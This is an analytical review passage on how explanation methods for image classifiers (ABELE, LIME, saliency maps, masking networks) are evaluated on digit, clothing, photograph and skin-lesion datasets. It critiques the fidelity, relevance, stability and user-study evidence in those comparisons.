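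The level of evaluation and the kind of result are separate choices. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) cites the user experiment that Ribeiro and colleagues ran for LIME as a good example of human-grounded evaluation, but a human-grounded study can record anything from users' preferences to their predictions. Doctors can also rate how much they like a heatmap without using it to make a diagnosis, and such a rating does not measure performance, even when it comes from experts.

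## ABELE against LIME on digits, clothing and small photographs

ABELE (Adversarial Black box Explainer generating Latent Exemplars) explains a classifier's decision by generating new images that resemble the original. In *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (presented in 2019, published in 2020), Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues compared it with LIME and five other saliency methods on small pictures of digits, clothes, animals and vehicles. They concluded that ABELE outperformed existing methods on surrogate fidelity, relevance, coherence and stability. The results are weaker evidence against LIME than they look, because the pictures were too small for LIME's default settings and most of the measures suit one kind of map better than the other.

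### How ABELE builds an explanation

Guidotti and colleagues objected that LIME's altered copies are not meaningful images, because hiding patches ignores how pixels relate to one another. ABELE instead generates images with an adversarial autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell the encoder's codes from random codes, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. After this training, a random code tends to decode into a plausible image. The codes had only 4 numbers for a digit, 8 for an item of clothing and 16 for a colour photograph.

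To explain one image, ABELE first encodes it. A genetic algorithm then generates neighbouring codes by varying and recombining codes over many rounds and keeping the most useful ones. The discriminator rejects codes that look invalid, the decoder turns the rest into images, and the classifier labels them. ABELE collects neighbours with the original label and with other labels, since a surrogate model needs both to learn where the label changes.

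Next, ABELE fits a decision tree that predicts the label from the code. The path that the original image's code takes through the tree becomes the rule. For a handwritten nine, the rule might be "if the first number is below 0.5 and the third is above −1, the label is nine". ABELE also extracts counter-rules, which are the paths to other labels that break the fewest conditions of the rule. For the nine, one might be "if the first number is 0.5 or more and the third is above −1, the label is four".

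ABELE then generates new random codes. Those that satisfy the rule and pass the discriminator become exemplars, images that should have the same label as the original. Codes that satisfy a counter-rule become counter-exemplars, similar images that should have a different label. The published procedure does not send these images back to the classifier, so their labels are only as reliable as the tree's predictions.

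The saliency map comes from the exemplars alone. For each pixel i, ABELE subtracts the exemplar's value from the original's and takes the median over all exemplars:

s[i] = median over exemplars h of (x[i] − h[i])

Here x is the original image. The invented values below run from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| Pixel | Original | Five exemplars | Median difference | Colour in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
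| A | 200 | 190, 195, 200, 205, 210 | 0 | yellow |
| B | 0 | 0, 150, 180, 200, 220 | −180 | red |
| C | 230 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 240 | 210 | blue |
| D | 120 | 20, 60, 120, 200, 240 | 0 | yellow |

Guidotti and colleagues interpret yellow areas as parts that must stay the same for the image to keep its label, and red and blue areas as parts that can change. They concluded from one map that a nine could have a more compact loop but that its leg was essential. Another map indicated that a boot could have a higher neck.

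The calculation does not fully support this interpretation. Pixel D is yellow even though it varies widely among the exemplars, because its positive and negative differences cancel out. A corner pixel in a picture of a digit is nearly always black, so it is yellow too, whether or not changing it would affect the classifier's output. To show that a yellow pixel must stay the same, ABELE would have to change it and observe a new label, but the map does not use the counter-exemplars, in which the label changes.

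The map also includes the autoencoder's errors, because ABELE subtracts generated images from a real one. On images the autoencoder was not trained on, the typical reconstruction error per pixel was 43.64 for digits, 30.15 for clothing and 45.12 for colour photographs, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255. The error for photographs was more than double the 20.26 on training images. The autoencoder compresses each photograph's 3,072 colour values into 16 numbers, so part of any red or blue area in the map may be detail that the decoder failed to reproduce.

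### Datasets, classifiers and rival methods

The benchmark used three standard image collections, each with ten classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, both in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, including birds, cats, cars and aeroplanes. For each collection, Guidotti and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a convolutional neural network.

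| Dataset | Random forest accuracy | Neural network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 92.2% |

ABELE's autoencoders were trained on 80% of each test set, and the explanations were evaluated on the other 20%, or 2,000 images. ABELE was compared with LIME and five saliency methods: the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, ε-LRP and occlusion. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. ε-LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. Occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the score changes. Grad-CAM was not included. The five saliency methods were run only on the neural networks, so on the random forests ABELE was compared only with LIME.

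### Surrogate fidelity

Guidotti and colleagues measured fidelity for both methods by how often the surrogate model gave the same label as the classifier. ABELE's decision tree agreed with the random forest more often than LIME's linear model did on all three datasets. LIME's model agreed slightly more often with the neural networks. ABELE's fidelity scores varied much less from image to image for both types of classifier.

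However, ABELE's tree was tested on predicting the labels of decoded images, while LIME's linear model was tested on predicting the labels of copies with hidden patches. The mix of labels also affects how often a surrogate agrees with the classifier. If 95% of the altered copies keep the original label, a surrogate that always predicts that label will agree 95% of the time without having learned anything. ABELE deliberately generates neighbours with different labels, whereas LIME's mix results from hiding patches at random.

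As written, the paper's fidelity formula also scores the tree on the same neighbours that ABELE used to fit it, and a large enough tree can memorise its training data. The fidelity results therefore show that each surrogate worked reasonably well within its own method, but not which saliency map better reflects the classifier, especially as ABELE's map comes from the exemplars rather than directly from the tree.

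### Relevance under black, grey and white masking

The relevance score tests the maps themselves. A program covers every pixel whose value in the map falls below a threshold and checks whether the classifier still gives the same label. The threshold τ is a percentile, so at τ = 70 roughly the lowest-ranked 70% of pixels disappear. Relevance is the share of images that keep their label:

relevance(τ) = (images with an unchanged label after masking) / (all images)

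If 8 out of 10 images keep their label, relevance is 0.8. A higher score is better, because it suggests that the remaining pixels were enough for the decision. Guidotti and colleagues repeated the test with black, grey and white as the covering colour.

On CIFAR-10, ABELE kept the most labels with each of the three colours. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it was among the best methods with grey or white. With black, it was about level with the other methods on Fashion-MNIST, but the full paper called its MNIST result "not good". However, *Explaining Image Classifiers Generating Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars from Latent Representations* (2020), a shorter paper by the same group, described that MNIST result as in line with the competitors.

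Black matches the background of these images, as zero fill does on the wafer maps, so it removes parts of the digit cleanly, while white adds what looks like ink to the background. Guidotti and colleagues attributed the changes in ranking partly to the covering colour and partly to the maps meaning different things.

The different meanings are a serious problem for this test. A high LIME value marks a patch that supports the label, so it makes sense to keep the high values and cover the low ones. In ABELE's map, the lowest values are red, those near zero are yellow, and the highest are blue, so the test as described covers red pixels first, then yellow, then blue. But yellow marks the parts that ABELE presents as essential, and blue marks parts that can change. Ranking the pixels by absolute value would not help, since the yellow pixels would then be covered first. Guidotti and colleagues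 do not describe any conversion of the map that would solve this.

The mismatch could explain the poor result on MNIST. Red pixels are mostly black in the original, so covering them with black changes little, but the next pixels covered include the unvarying core of the digit. The mismatch also means that ABELE's good scores on CIFAR-10 are not evidence that the classifier needs its yellow areas.

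An uninformative map can score well on relevance, as it can on average drop. If every pixel has the same value, the program covers nothing and relevance is perfect. LIME can produce such a map when it treats a small image as a single superpixel.

### The local Lipschitz estimate

For coherence and stability, Guidotti and colleagues used the local Lipschitz estimate, which they took from *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018). The formula is:

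L(x) = max over neighbours x′ of ‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

Here s(x) is the map for image x, and the double bars mean Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all pixels. If two pixels change by 0.03 and 0.04 and the others stay the same, the distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. Suppose that an image has three neighbours:

| Neighbour | Change in the image | Change in the map | Ratio |
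|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The estimate is the highest ratio, 1.5. Lower values mean a more stable explanation. Adding neighbours can raise the estimate but not lower it, so the result depends on how thoroughly the researchers search.

For coherence, the neighbours were other real images with the same label. For stability, they were copies of the image with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The stability results for the neural networks were as follows, with each figure averaged over the test images:

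| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABELE | 0.380 | 0.455 | 0.575 |
| Plain gradient | 0.393 | 0.415 | 0.468 |
| Gradient × input | 0.729 | 0.490 | 0.518 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.776 | 0.554 | 0.561 |
| Occlusion | 0.726 | 0.908 | 0.957 |
| LIME | 1.485 | 1.616 | 1.898 |

ε-LRP scored the same as gradient × input throughout. LIME was last on every dataset, and on MNIST its value was almost four times ABELE's. The coherence results were nearly identical, with 0.380 for ABELE and 1.475 for LIME on MNIST. On the random forests, LIME's stability values were between 2.8 and 3.9 times as high as ABELE's.

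In Guidotti and colleagues' results, the plain gradient had the lowest value on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ABELE had the lowest on MNIST by a margin smaller than the spread between images. These results do not support their claim that gradient × input and integrated gradients performed best.

### Whether the maps shared a scale

The local Lipschitz estimate depends on the units of the map. If every value in the small example's maps were ten times as large, the ratio of 1.5 would become 15, although the pixel ranking and the colours on the screen would not change. Because LIME weights, gradients and ABELE's brightness differences have different units, a fair comparison would first put the maps on a common scale, for example by dividing each one by its overall magnitude. Guidotti and colleagues do not mention doing this.

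Judging by their numbers, they seem to have rescaled something. ABELE's formula subtracts the typical exemplar from the image. If noise alters the image but not the exemplars, the map changes by exactly as much as the image, so the ratio of the two changes is 1. Without rescaling, the ratio could fall to 0.380 only if the exemplars changed closely with the noise, which is implausible for images generated from four numbers.

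The stated limit on the neighbours, a distance of 0.1, also suggests rescaling. Even with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white moves the image by a distance of 1. Nearly all noisy copies and other real digits would lie outside the limit unless Guidotti and colleagues had also rescaled the distances. They give no details, so readers cannot tell whether each method's maps were rescaled in the same way. The gap of almost four to one is therefore not a reliable measure of how much less stable LIME is.

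LIME's patches cause another difficulty because every pixel in a superpixel has the same value, so the distance between maps counts a change in one weight many times. If the weight of a 400-pixel superpixel changes by 0.1, the map moves by 0.1 × √400 = 2, while the same change in a single pixel moves it by only 0.1. On a 28-by-28 image, which has 784 pixels, a few large superpixels can produce a high estimate from small changes in the surrogate.

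The classifier affects the estimate as well. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit for C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous inputs, and for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies:

L = (largest gradient of the classifier) / (2σ)

where σ is the amount of noise in the copies. A classifier with a steeper output can thus make an explanation less stable, even when the method and its settings stay the same.

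Independent experiments also found LIME unstable on digits. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) added faint noise to an MNIST digit, and LIME's map changed dramatically while the classifier's probability hardly moved. They then replaced the random noise with a search for the worst case near each of 100 digits, and LIME was again the most affected method. They attributed this to its sparse superpixels. Their estimates have the same problem with units, but it does not affect the visible changes in the maps. In their work on self-explaining networks, they generally used only 100 altered copies for each LIME explanation, a tenth of the image software's default, which makes the weights noisier.

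A low estimate is not always a good sign, because an explanation that filters out noise will look stable even if the classifier reacts to that noise. Guidotti and colleagues credited ABELE's stability to its autoencoder, a type of network that can also remove noise from images. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued that the right standard depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a classifier may want the explanation to include the classifier's reactions to noise, while someone studying the subject of the images needs features that matter consistently.

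More consistent explanations can also match the object less well. SLICE modifies LIME to give more consistent explanations. Bandyopadhyay et al., in *Reproducibility Study of ’SLICE’*, confirmed that it did so, but found that the original LIME often overlapped better with the object's outline.

### LIME on images of 28 by 28 pixels

In the 2019 benchmark, LIME's maps for digits and clothing covered nearly the whole content of each image, and Guidotti and colleagues suspected that the segmentation was the cause. LIME's default segmentation algorithm, quickshift, smooths its estimate of pixel density over a region set to 4 pixels wide. That is less than 2% of the width of a typical 224-pixel photograph but a seventh of the width of an MNIST image. *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that segments merge in low-resolution images and recommends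 a smaller setting. It also shows poor LIME explanations for CIFAR-10, although the paper was promoting a rival method.

Bodria and colleagues, who include two of ABELE's creators, reached the same conclusion in 2021. They found that, without adjustment, LIME's segmentation did not work on small images and could select the whole image as one superpixel. Their benchmark of nine saliency methods, which used deletion and insertion scores on 100 images per dataset, shows how much image size matters. The ImageNet photographs were much larger than the images in the other datasets.

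| Method | MNIST insertion | MNIST deletion | CIFAR-10 insertion | CIFAR-10 deletion | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.807 | 0.388 | 0.41 | 0.221 | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.941 | 0.297 | 0.57 | 0.153 | 0.21 | 0.139 |
| XRAI | 0.956 | 0.151 | 0.58 | 0.144 | 0.40 | 0.086 |
| RISE | 0.978 | 0.120 | 0.61 | 0.124 | 0.50 | 0.044 |

LIME ranked last of the nine methods on both scores for MNIST, but it beat Grad-CAM on both scores for ImageNet. The classifiers also differed, so image size may not explain the whole reversal. XRAI did far better than LIME on the same digits, although it also divides the image into segments. It repeats the segmentation several times with different segments and adds up integrated gradients within them. XRAI's results suggest that LIME did poorly on the digits because of its settings rather than because it uses segments.

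ABELE's better results than LIME's on 28-by-28 and 32-by-32 images therefore mostly show how LIME performs with unsuitable patches. Guidotti and colleagues did not report tuning the segmentation or repeating the comparison on larger photographs. Bodria and colleagues included ABELE in their survey but did not score its map by deletion or insertion.

The comparison included running times, given to the nearest order of magnitude. ABELE took about 2,000 seconds, more than half an hour, to explain one MNIST digit, while LIME took about 1 second and Grad-CAM about 0.1. On CIFAR-10, ABELE took about 1,800 seconds and LIME about 10. At that speed, ABELE would be impractical for checking thousands of decisions, even if its maps were better.

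### Understandability without a test on people

Guidotti and colleagues wrote that ABELE provides "the most useful and interpretable explanations". For the saliency maps, they based this claim on their own inspection. They found LIME's maps unconvincing because the marked areas covered so much of the image and were either entirely positive or entirely negative. They also doubted that users could work out the classifier's reasoning from the gradient maps, which consisted of scattered red and blue dots.

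ABELE's maps are not easy to read either. A reader used to LIME would expect a strong colour to mean strong evidence, but in ABELE's maps strong differences mark the parts that can change. The colour scheme has also varied. In the original paper, yellow marked the parts that must stay the same, while in an example from Bodria and colleagues, yellow and green marked the parts that could change and grey marked those that could not.

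The example images may be more helpful than the map. For one image of a nine, some exemplars looked very much like a four but still had a closed upper loop. In the counter-exemplars, a gap in the loop turned the digit into a four, and a lower part that was too thin turned it into a seven. ABELE can also generate a series of images between the original and a counter-exemplar, which shows roughly where the label changes, while LIME offers nothing comparable.

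Guidotti and colleagues could not test these images on people, so they used a simple program that gives each new image the label of the most similar example. With one to four examples, ABELE's images produced more accurate labels than real images picked by two standard selection methods. With more examples, ABELE's images began to cause labelling errors, and one of the rival methods did better. The test shows that a few generated images can represent a class well, but it is weak evidence that they help people understand a decision, because the program only compares pixels.

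They proposed a proper experiment as future work, in which people would use ABELE's explanations to answer multiple-choice questions and researchers would score the answers. They also planned to try the method on medical images, and *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023) later applied it to photographs of skin lesions.

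## ABELE against LIME on skin lesions, with doctors and laypeople

A group that included ABELE's lead developer, Riccardo Guidotti, later used the method to explain a skin lesion classifier. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 156 people, some of them medically trained, about the explanations. *Improving trust and confidence in medical skin lesion diagnosis* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2023) reports the same survey and adds a comparison of saliency maps in which ABELE beat LIME by a wide margin. The survey used only ABELE's explanations, so it cannot show which of the two methods people understand better.

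### The classifier

The classifier was a ResNet, a convolutional network, which Metta and colleagues fine-tuned on ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 labelled photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. These dermoscopic photographs, taken through a magnifying instrument held against the skin, show eight kinds of lesion, including melanoma, the most dangerous, and melanocytic nevi, or common moles. The network received them at 224 by 224 pixels, a size that suits LIME's default segmentation much better than the tiny images of digits and clothes in the original benchmark.

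The network's balanced accuracy was 0.838 on the 20% of images that Metta and colleagues held back from training. Balanced accuracy is the share of correctly labelled images in each class, averaged over the classes, so rare lesions count as much as common moles. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* reports a score of only 0.488 on the challenge's official test set. That set also contains lesions outside the eight classes, which may have lowered the score because the network was not tuned to reject them. Both papers about the survey give only the higher figure, although a doctor has much less reason to be confident in a classifier that scores 0.488.

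### Changes to the autoencoder

ABELE's original type of autoencoder failed on these photographs because of mode collapse, in which a network generates only a few kinds of image. This would ruin ABELE's explanations because the exemplars for very different lesions would look alike. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* lists the photographs' high resolution and the shortage of images of some lesions as possible causes, and describes three remedies.

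The main change was to train the autoencoder in stages. It first learned to reconstruct photographs shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, and the width of the images then doubled at each stage until it reached 224. Each stage started with the weights from the previous one, so the network learned the overall shape of a lesion before the fine detail. The researchers also added random noise to the input images to make it harder for the network to succeed by copying them. Finally, they changed the discriminator so that it compared all the samples in a batch and rejected batches whose samples were too similar.

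The new autoencoder compresses each photograph into 256 numbers, compared with 16 for the small colour photographs in the first benchmark. Its typical reconstruction error ranged from 0.08 for the most common lesion to 0.24 for the rarest. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as these figures suggest, 0.24 is almost a quarter of the full range. ABELE builds its maps by subtracting generated images from the photograph, so the maps are probably least reliable for the rarest lesions.

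### What the user sees

A web application shows the photograph and the classifier's label, along with four synthetic lesions as exemplars and one as a counter-exemplar. For the counter-exemplar, the program looks for a generated image with a similar latent code that the classifier confidently assigns to another class. In one example, the classifier labelled the photograph melanoma, and the counter-exemplar was a similar-looking dermatofibroma, a benign growth.

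The application also lists how many of the generated neighbours received each label. For one mole, *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* reports 41 neighbours labelled as moles, 26 as benign keratosis, 18 as basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer), 11 as dermatofibroma and 4 as actinic keratosis. These counts are not probabilities, because ABELE deliberately generates neighbours with other labels, but a doctor could easily mistake them for probabilities.

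ABELE hides the decision rule from the user. For the same mole, the rule had six conditions, one of which was that number 7 in the latent code must be above −1.01. Below that value, the surrogate tree's label changed to basal cell carcinoma. Such a rule is useful for generating images, but a doctor can learn nothing from it because nobody knows what number 7 stands for.

An early version of the display included the saliency map, with brown for areas that supported the label and green for areas that counted against it. Metta and colleagues do not mention a map when they describe the version they used to prepare the survey.

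### Deletion and insertion scores

Metta and colleagues compared ABELE's maps with those of LIME and LORE on 200 photographs. LORE (Local Rule-Based Explanations) is an older method that fits a decision tree to altered copies of the input, and on images it works with segments, as LIME does. The average scores were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
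| LIME | 0.736 | 0.417 |
| LORE | 0.711 | 0.471 |
| ABELE | 0.461 | 0.748 |

ABELE's lead is so large that it probably isn't due to chance in which 200 photographs were used. Metta and colleagues attributed the lead to ABELE's finer maps, since LIME and LORE can only mark whole segments.

LIME's scores are suspiciously bad, however. As the example with four regions showed, a map's insertion area equals the deletion area for the reverse order if both tests use the same fill. On that assumption, the classifier's score would have fallen faster if LIME's lowest-ranked pixels had been removed first (an area of 0.417) than it did when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first (0.736). A random ranking would average the same area in both tests, so LIME did worse than chance, and so did LORE. Coarse segments alone do not explain this, because Petsiuk and colleagues found the normal pattern for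 LIME on ImageNet photographs, with a deletion area far below its insertion area.

The fill colour is one possible cause. If it was black, a covered mole would still look like a dark spot on pale skin, so a map that correctly marked the mole could do badly on deletion. It could do badly on insertion too, because a dark mole hardly stands out on a black canvas. Unsuitable segments or a mistake in ordering the pixels might also produce such scores. Metta and colleagues report neither the fill colour nor LIME's settings, such as the segmentation algorithm and the number of altered copies, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

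Metta and colleagues also do not say how they turned ABELE's map into a ranking. Ranking the largest differences first would contradict the original reading of the map, in which large differences mark the parts that can change. It might still produce good scores, because lesions vary more from image to image than the skin around them, so the largest differences would probably fall on the lesion whichever classifier ABELE was explaining. A control map that marked only the lesion's outline would show how much of ABELE's advantage comes from this, but they did not report one.

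### The survey

Participants signed up online and read a short introduction to the types of lesion. About 94% had a scientific background, and 27% of these had completed studies in medicine or dermatology. The survey had ten questions, each with the same four parts:

1. Participants saw an unlabelled photograph together with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars, and chose between two diagnoses.
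2. They saw a photograph with the classifier's label and rated their confidence in the label from 0 to 100.
3. They saw the same photograph and label with ABELE's explanation and rated their confidence again.
4. They rated how much the exemplars and counter-exemplars had helped and how much they trusted ABELE's explanations.

For the sixth question, Metta and colleagues chose a photograph that the classifier had labelled wrongly, and the explanation supported the wrong label. The labels in the other nine questions were correct. Participants never learned whether their answers or the classifier's labels were right. They could skip questions, and the analysis included everyone who completed at least one.

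In the first part, participants chose the correct diagnosis 82.02% of the time. The average was 91.26% for people trained in medicine or dermatology and 78.67% for everyone else, while guessing would give 50%. These are good results for laypeople, but no comparison group saw the photographs without explanations. Doctors would recognise many of the lesions unaided, and laypeople could do well by picking the synthetic images that looked most like the photograph. The scores therefore do not show that ABELE improved anyone's diagnoses or helped people understand the classifier.

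### Confidence in right and wrong labels

Average confidence in the classifier's label rose from 67.69% before the explanation to 77.12% after it. It rose most, by 21.95 points, on the sixth question, where the label was wrong. Metta and colleagues give separate figures for experts and non-experts on each question. The table below averages the nine questions with correct labels and shows the sixth separately.

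| Group | Correct labels, before | Correct labels, after | Wrong label, before | Wrong label, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 73.2 | 80.7 | 39.2 | 61.8 |
| Non-experts | 68.9 | 77.1 | 54.4 | 76.3 |

Before seeing an explanation, both groups were less confident in the wrong label than in the correct ones, by 14.5 points for non-experts and 34 for experts. After the explanation, the gap shrank to 19 points for experts and to less than one point for non-experts, whose confidence no longer helped to tell a wrong label from a right one. Only one question had a wrong label, and another photograph might have given a different result, but the finding suggests that higher confidence is not a benefit in itself.

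Metta and colleagues do not say how many experts took part, but the number may be very small. All 20 of the experts' average ratings, two for each question, are multiples of 0.2. Whole-number ratings from five people always average to a multiple of 0.2, but ratings from a larger group would be very unlikely to do so all 20 times.

They interpreted the sixth question's result as a two-step reaction, in which people first reject wrong advice, then adapt when further advice agrees with it. A simpler explanation is that ABELE produces images to match whatever label the classifier assigns, so four convincing pictures of the wrong disease may look like independent evidence for it, although they all come from the same mistake.

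Metta and colleagues also examined whether the wrong advice reduced confidence later. Among all participants, average confidence was 68.75% for the first five questions, 60.03% for the sixth and 66.71% for the last four, which was not a statistically significant drop. Among medical experts, it fell from 78.04% to 56.19% and then recovered only to 63.95%. The researchers concluded that wrong advice makes experts trust a model less. But the survey had no group that received correct advice on the sixth question, so the last four photographs may have been harder to judge.

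Experts and non-experts rated the exemplars as more helpful than the counter-exemplars, and experts found both kinds of image more helpful than non-experts did. Metta and colleagues suggested that the counter-exemplars were rated lower because there were eight possible diagnoses, so each counter-exemplar illustrated just one of seven alternatives. With two possible diagnoses, it would illustrate the only alternative. The ratings measure how helpful the images seemed. The survey did not compare the diagnoses of people who saw only exemplars with those of people who saw only counter-exemplars.

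### Diagnostic accuracy with and without explanations

Two larger studies of doctors included the control condition that the ABELE survey lacked and measured confidence or diagnosis, although neither used ABELE or LIME. In the earlier one, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians had to tell melanomas from moles. The study's system looks for features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion. It names the features in words and outlines where it found them.

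The clinicians worked first without help, then with the system's diagnosis alone, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. Their balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% without help to 72.3% with the diagnosis alone. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. However, the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by an average of 12% and their trust in the system by 18%.

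The clinicians also agreed with the system's wrong diagnoses slightly more often when they saw explanations (67.9% compared with 63%). This difference could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the result for the sixth question of the ABELE survey.

The later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a benefit. It tested an improved version of the system on 76 dermatologists, who diagnosed 16 images each. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the system's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation, a statistically significant gain of 2.8 points. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. They had already diagnosed the same images without explanations, so part of the gain may come from taking a second look.

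Explanations can therefore improve diagnosis a little, at least when they use dermatologists' own terms. This is not evidence for ABELE or LIME. A LIME map only marks patches, so the doctor has to work out what in the patch mattered. With ABELE's exemplars, the doctor has to decide which of the visible similarities the classifier relied on.

### Other dermatology comparisons

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison between ABELE and LIME on skin lesions. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2024) included LIME and Grad-CAM among seven methods for skin lesion classifiers but left out ABELE. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a review of skin cancer research, found 26 papers that used explanations. Grad-CAM was the most common image-based technique, used in seven of them.

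Many researchers still check such maps by eye. In *Interpretable AI for Skin Screening* (2026), Aracne, Caroprese and colleagues looked at Grad-CAM maps for melanomas, basal cell carcinomas and moles, and concluded that their network consistently focused on the lesion. This is reassuring, but a classifier that focuses on the lesion may also use other evidence. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) cites an audit that used generated images and dermatologists' judgement to examine five dermatology classifiers. The classifiers used the pigment patterns that dermatologists look for, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

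Like the sepia tone that LIME could not explain, colour balance is a property of the whole image, so a heat map cannot display it properly. Generated images could show it if the autoencoder reproduces colour accurately and someone notices the change. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* describes how to test this kind of claim by training control classifiers to detect one known feature and checking whether an explanation method identifies it. Metta and colleagues had no such control, so they could not check whether ABELE's images or maps identified the features their classifier used.

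## Networks trained to draw the explanation

By default, LIME queries the classifier 1,000 times for every image, whereas an explainer network does most of its computation once, during training. Researchers usually compare these networks with Grad-CAM, RISE and similar methods, so there is little direct evidence of how they compare with LIME.

### An early masking network

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a network to output a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel of the photograph X, and 0 replaces it with the same pixel of an alternative image A:

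Φ(X, M) = X·M + A·(1 − M)

A good mask, by their definition, marks a small region that is enough for a confident classification and without which the classifier is no longer confident. They trained the network to minimise

L(M) = λ₁·TV(M) + λ₂·AV(M) − log f꜀(Φ(X, M)) + λ₃·f꜀(Φ(X, 1 − M))^λ₄

Here f꜀ is the classifier's probability for class c, and the λ values weight the terms. AV is the mean value of the mask. TV, the total variation, sums the squared differences between neighbouring mask pixels, so it is high for speckled masks. The third term is low when the classifier gives class c a high probability from the kept region alone, and the last is low when it gives class c a low probability from the rest of the image.

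The last two terms are both necessary. In a photograph of several seals, the smallest region that was enough for the classifier contained part of one seal's face, and the classifier was still more than 90% confident. Removing all the evidence for "seal" meant removing a much larger region.

A mask can also lower the loss by fooling the classifier. One of Dabkowski and Gal's masks changed a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly, but the classifier no longer recognised the cat. To discourage such masks, they penalised speckle and varied the alternative image at random. Half the time it was a strongly blurred copy of the photograph, and otherwise a random colour with added noise.

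The network receives a class as well as an image. When Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the true label, the network ignored it and masked the dominant object. They therefore supplied a false label 30% of the time and in those cases applied only the area penalty, which is lowest for an empty mask. This solved the problem, but the training signal for a false label does not depend on the classifier. If the classifier mistakes a spaniel for an Irish setter, the network will tend to return an empty mask for "Irish setter", although a user might well want that mistake explained.

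Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate masking network for each of three classifiers, using 250,000 ImageNet photographs, and could then explain more than 100 images per second. In a localisation test on GoogLeNet, a box around the mask missed the object in 36.9% of images, compared with 41.7% for the plain gradient and 46.3% for a fixed box in the centre of the image. The test did not include LIME. The masking network also had an advantage because it contained a ResNet-50 already trained to recognise ImageNet objects. Dabkowski and Gal obtained recognisable masks on CIFAR-10 without this pre-training, but they acknowledged that their network might have its own biases.

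### A loss with four terms

In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) designed an explainer that outputs one mask per class in a single pass, so a user can compare the evidence for "cat" with the evidence for "dog". For the explainer, they trained DeepLabV3, an architecture for outlining objects, from scratch. They fine-tuned two classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on PASCAL VOC-2007 and Microsoft COCO-2014, whose photographs can have several labels each, and then froze the classifiers.

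During training, a program merges the masks for all the true labels into a target mask m by taking the highest value at each pixel. It merges the masks for all other classes into a non-target mask n in the same way. The classifier then processes two versions of the photograph, one with everything outside the target mask blacked out and one with everything inside it blacked out. The loss is a weighted sum:

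L = classification + λₑ·entropy + λₐ·area + λₜ·smoothness

The classification term measures how well the classifier assigns the true labels to the kept part:

−(1/C) Σ [ y꜀ log p꜀ + (1 − y꜀) log(1 − p꜀) ]

C is the number of classes, p꜀ is the classifier's probability for class c, and y꜀ is 1 if the photograph has that label and 0 otherwise. Without this term, the explainer would only have to keep the classifier from recognising the object in the rest of the image, and a mask could do that without containing enough of the object to be recognisable itself.

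The entropy term, (1/C) Σ p̃꜀ log p̃꜀, uses the classifier's probabilities for what remains of the image after the marked region is blacked out. It is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With four classes, the term is −0.35 when each has a probability of 25%, and −0.04 when one has 97% and the others have 1% each. Without this term, a fragment such as the single seal's face would count as a good mask even if the rest of the photograph contained plenty of further evidence.

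Without the area term, the mask could keep the whole photograph. The classifier would then receive the original image in one version and a black rectangle in the other, which would satisfy both terms above. The area term adds the mean values of m and n, and a penalty for any true class whose mask is smaller than a set minimum or larger than a set maximum. Including n matters because the masks for absent classes never reach the classifier. Without a penalty on their area, the loss would be no higher if the "horse" mask covered an entire photograph of a cat.

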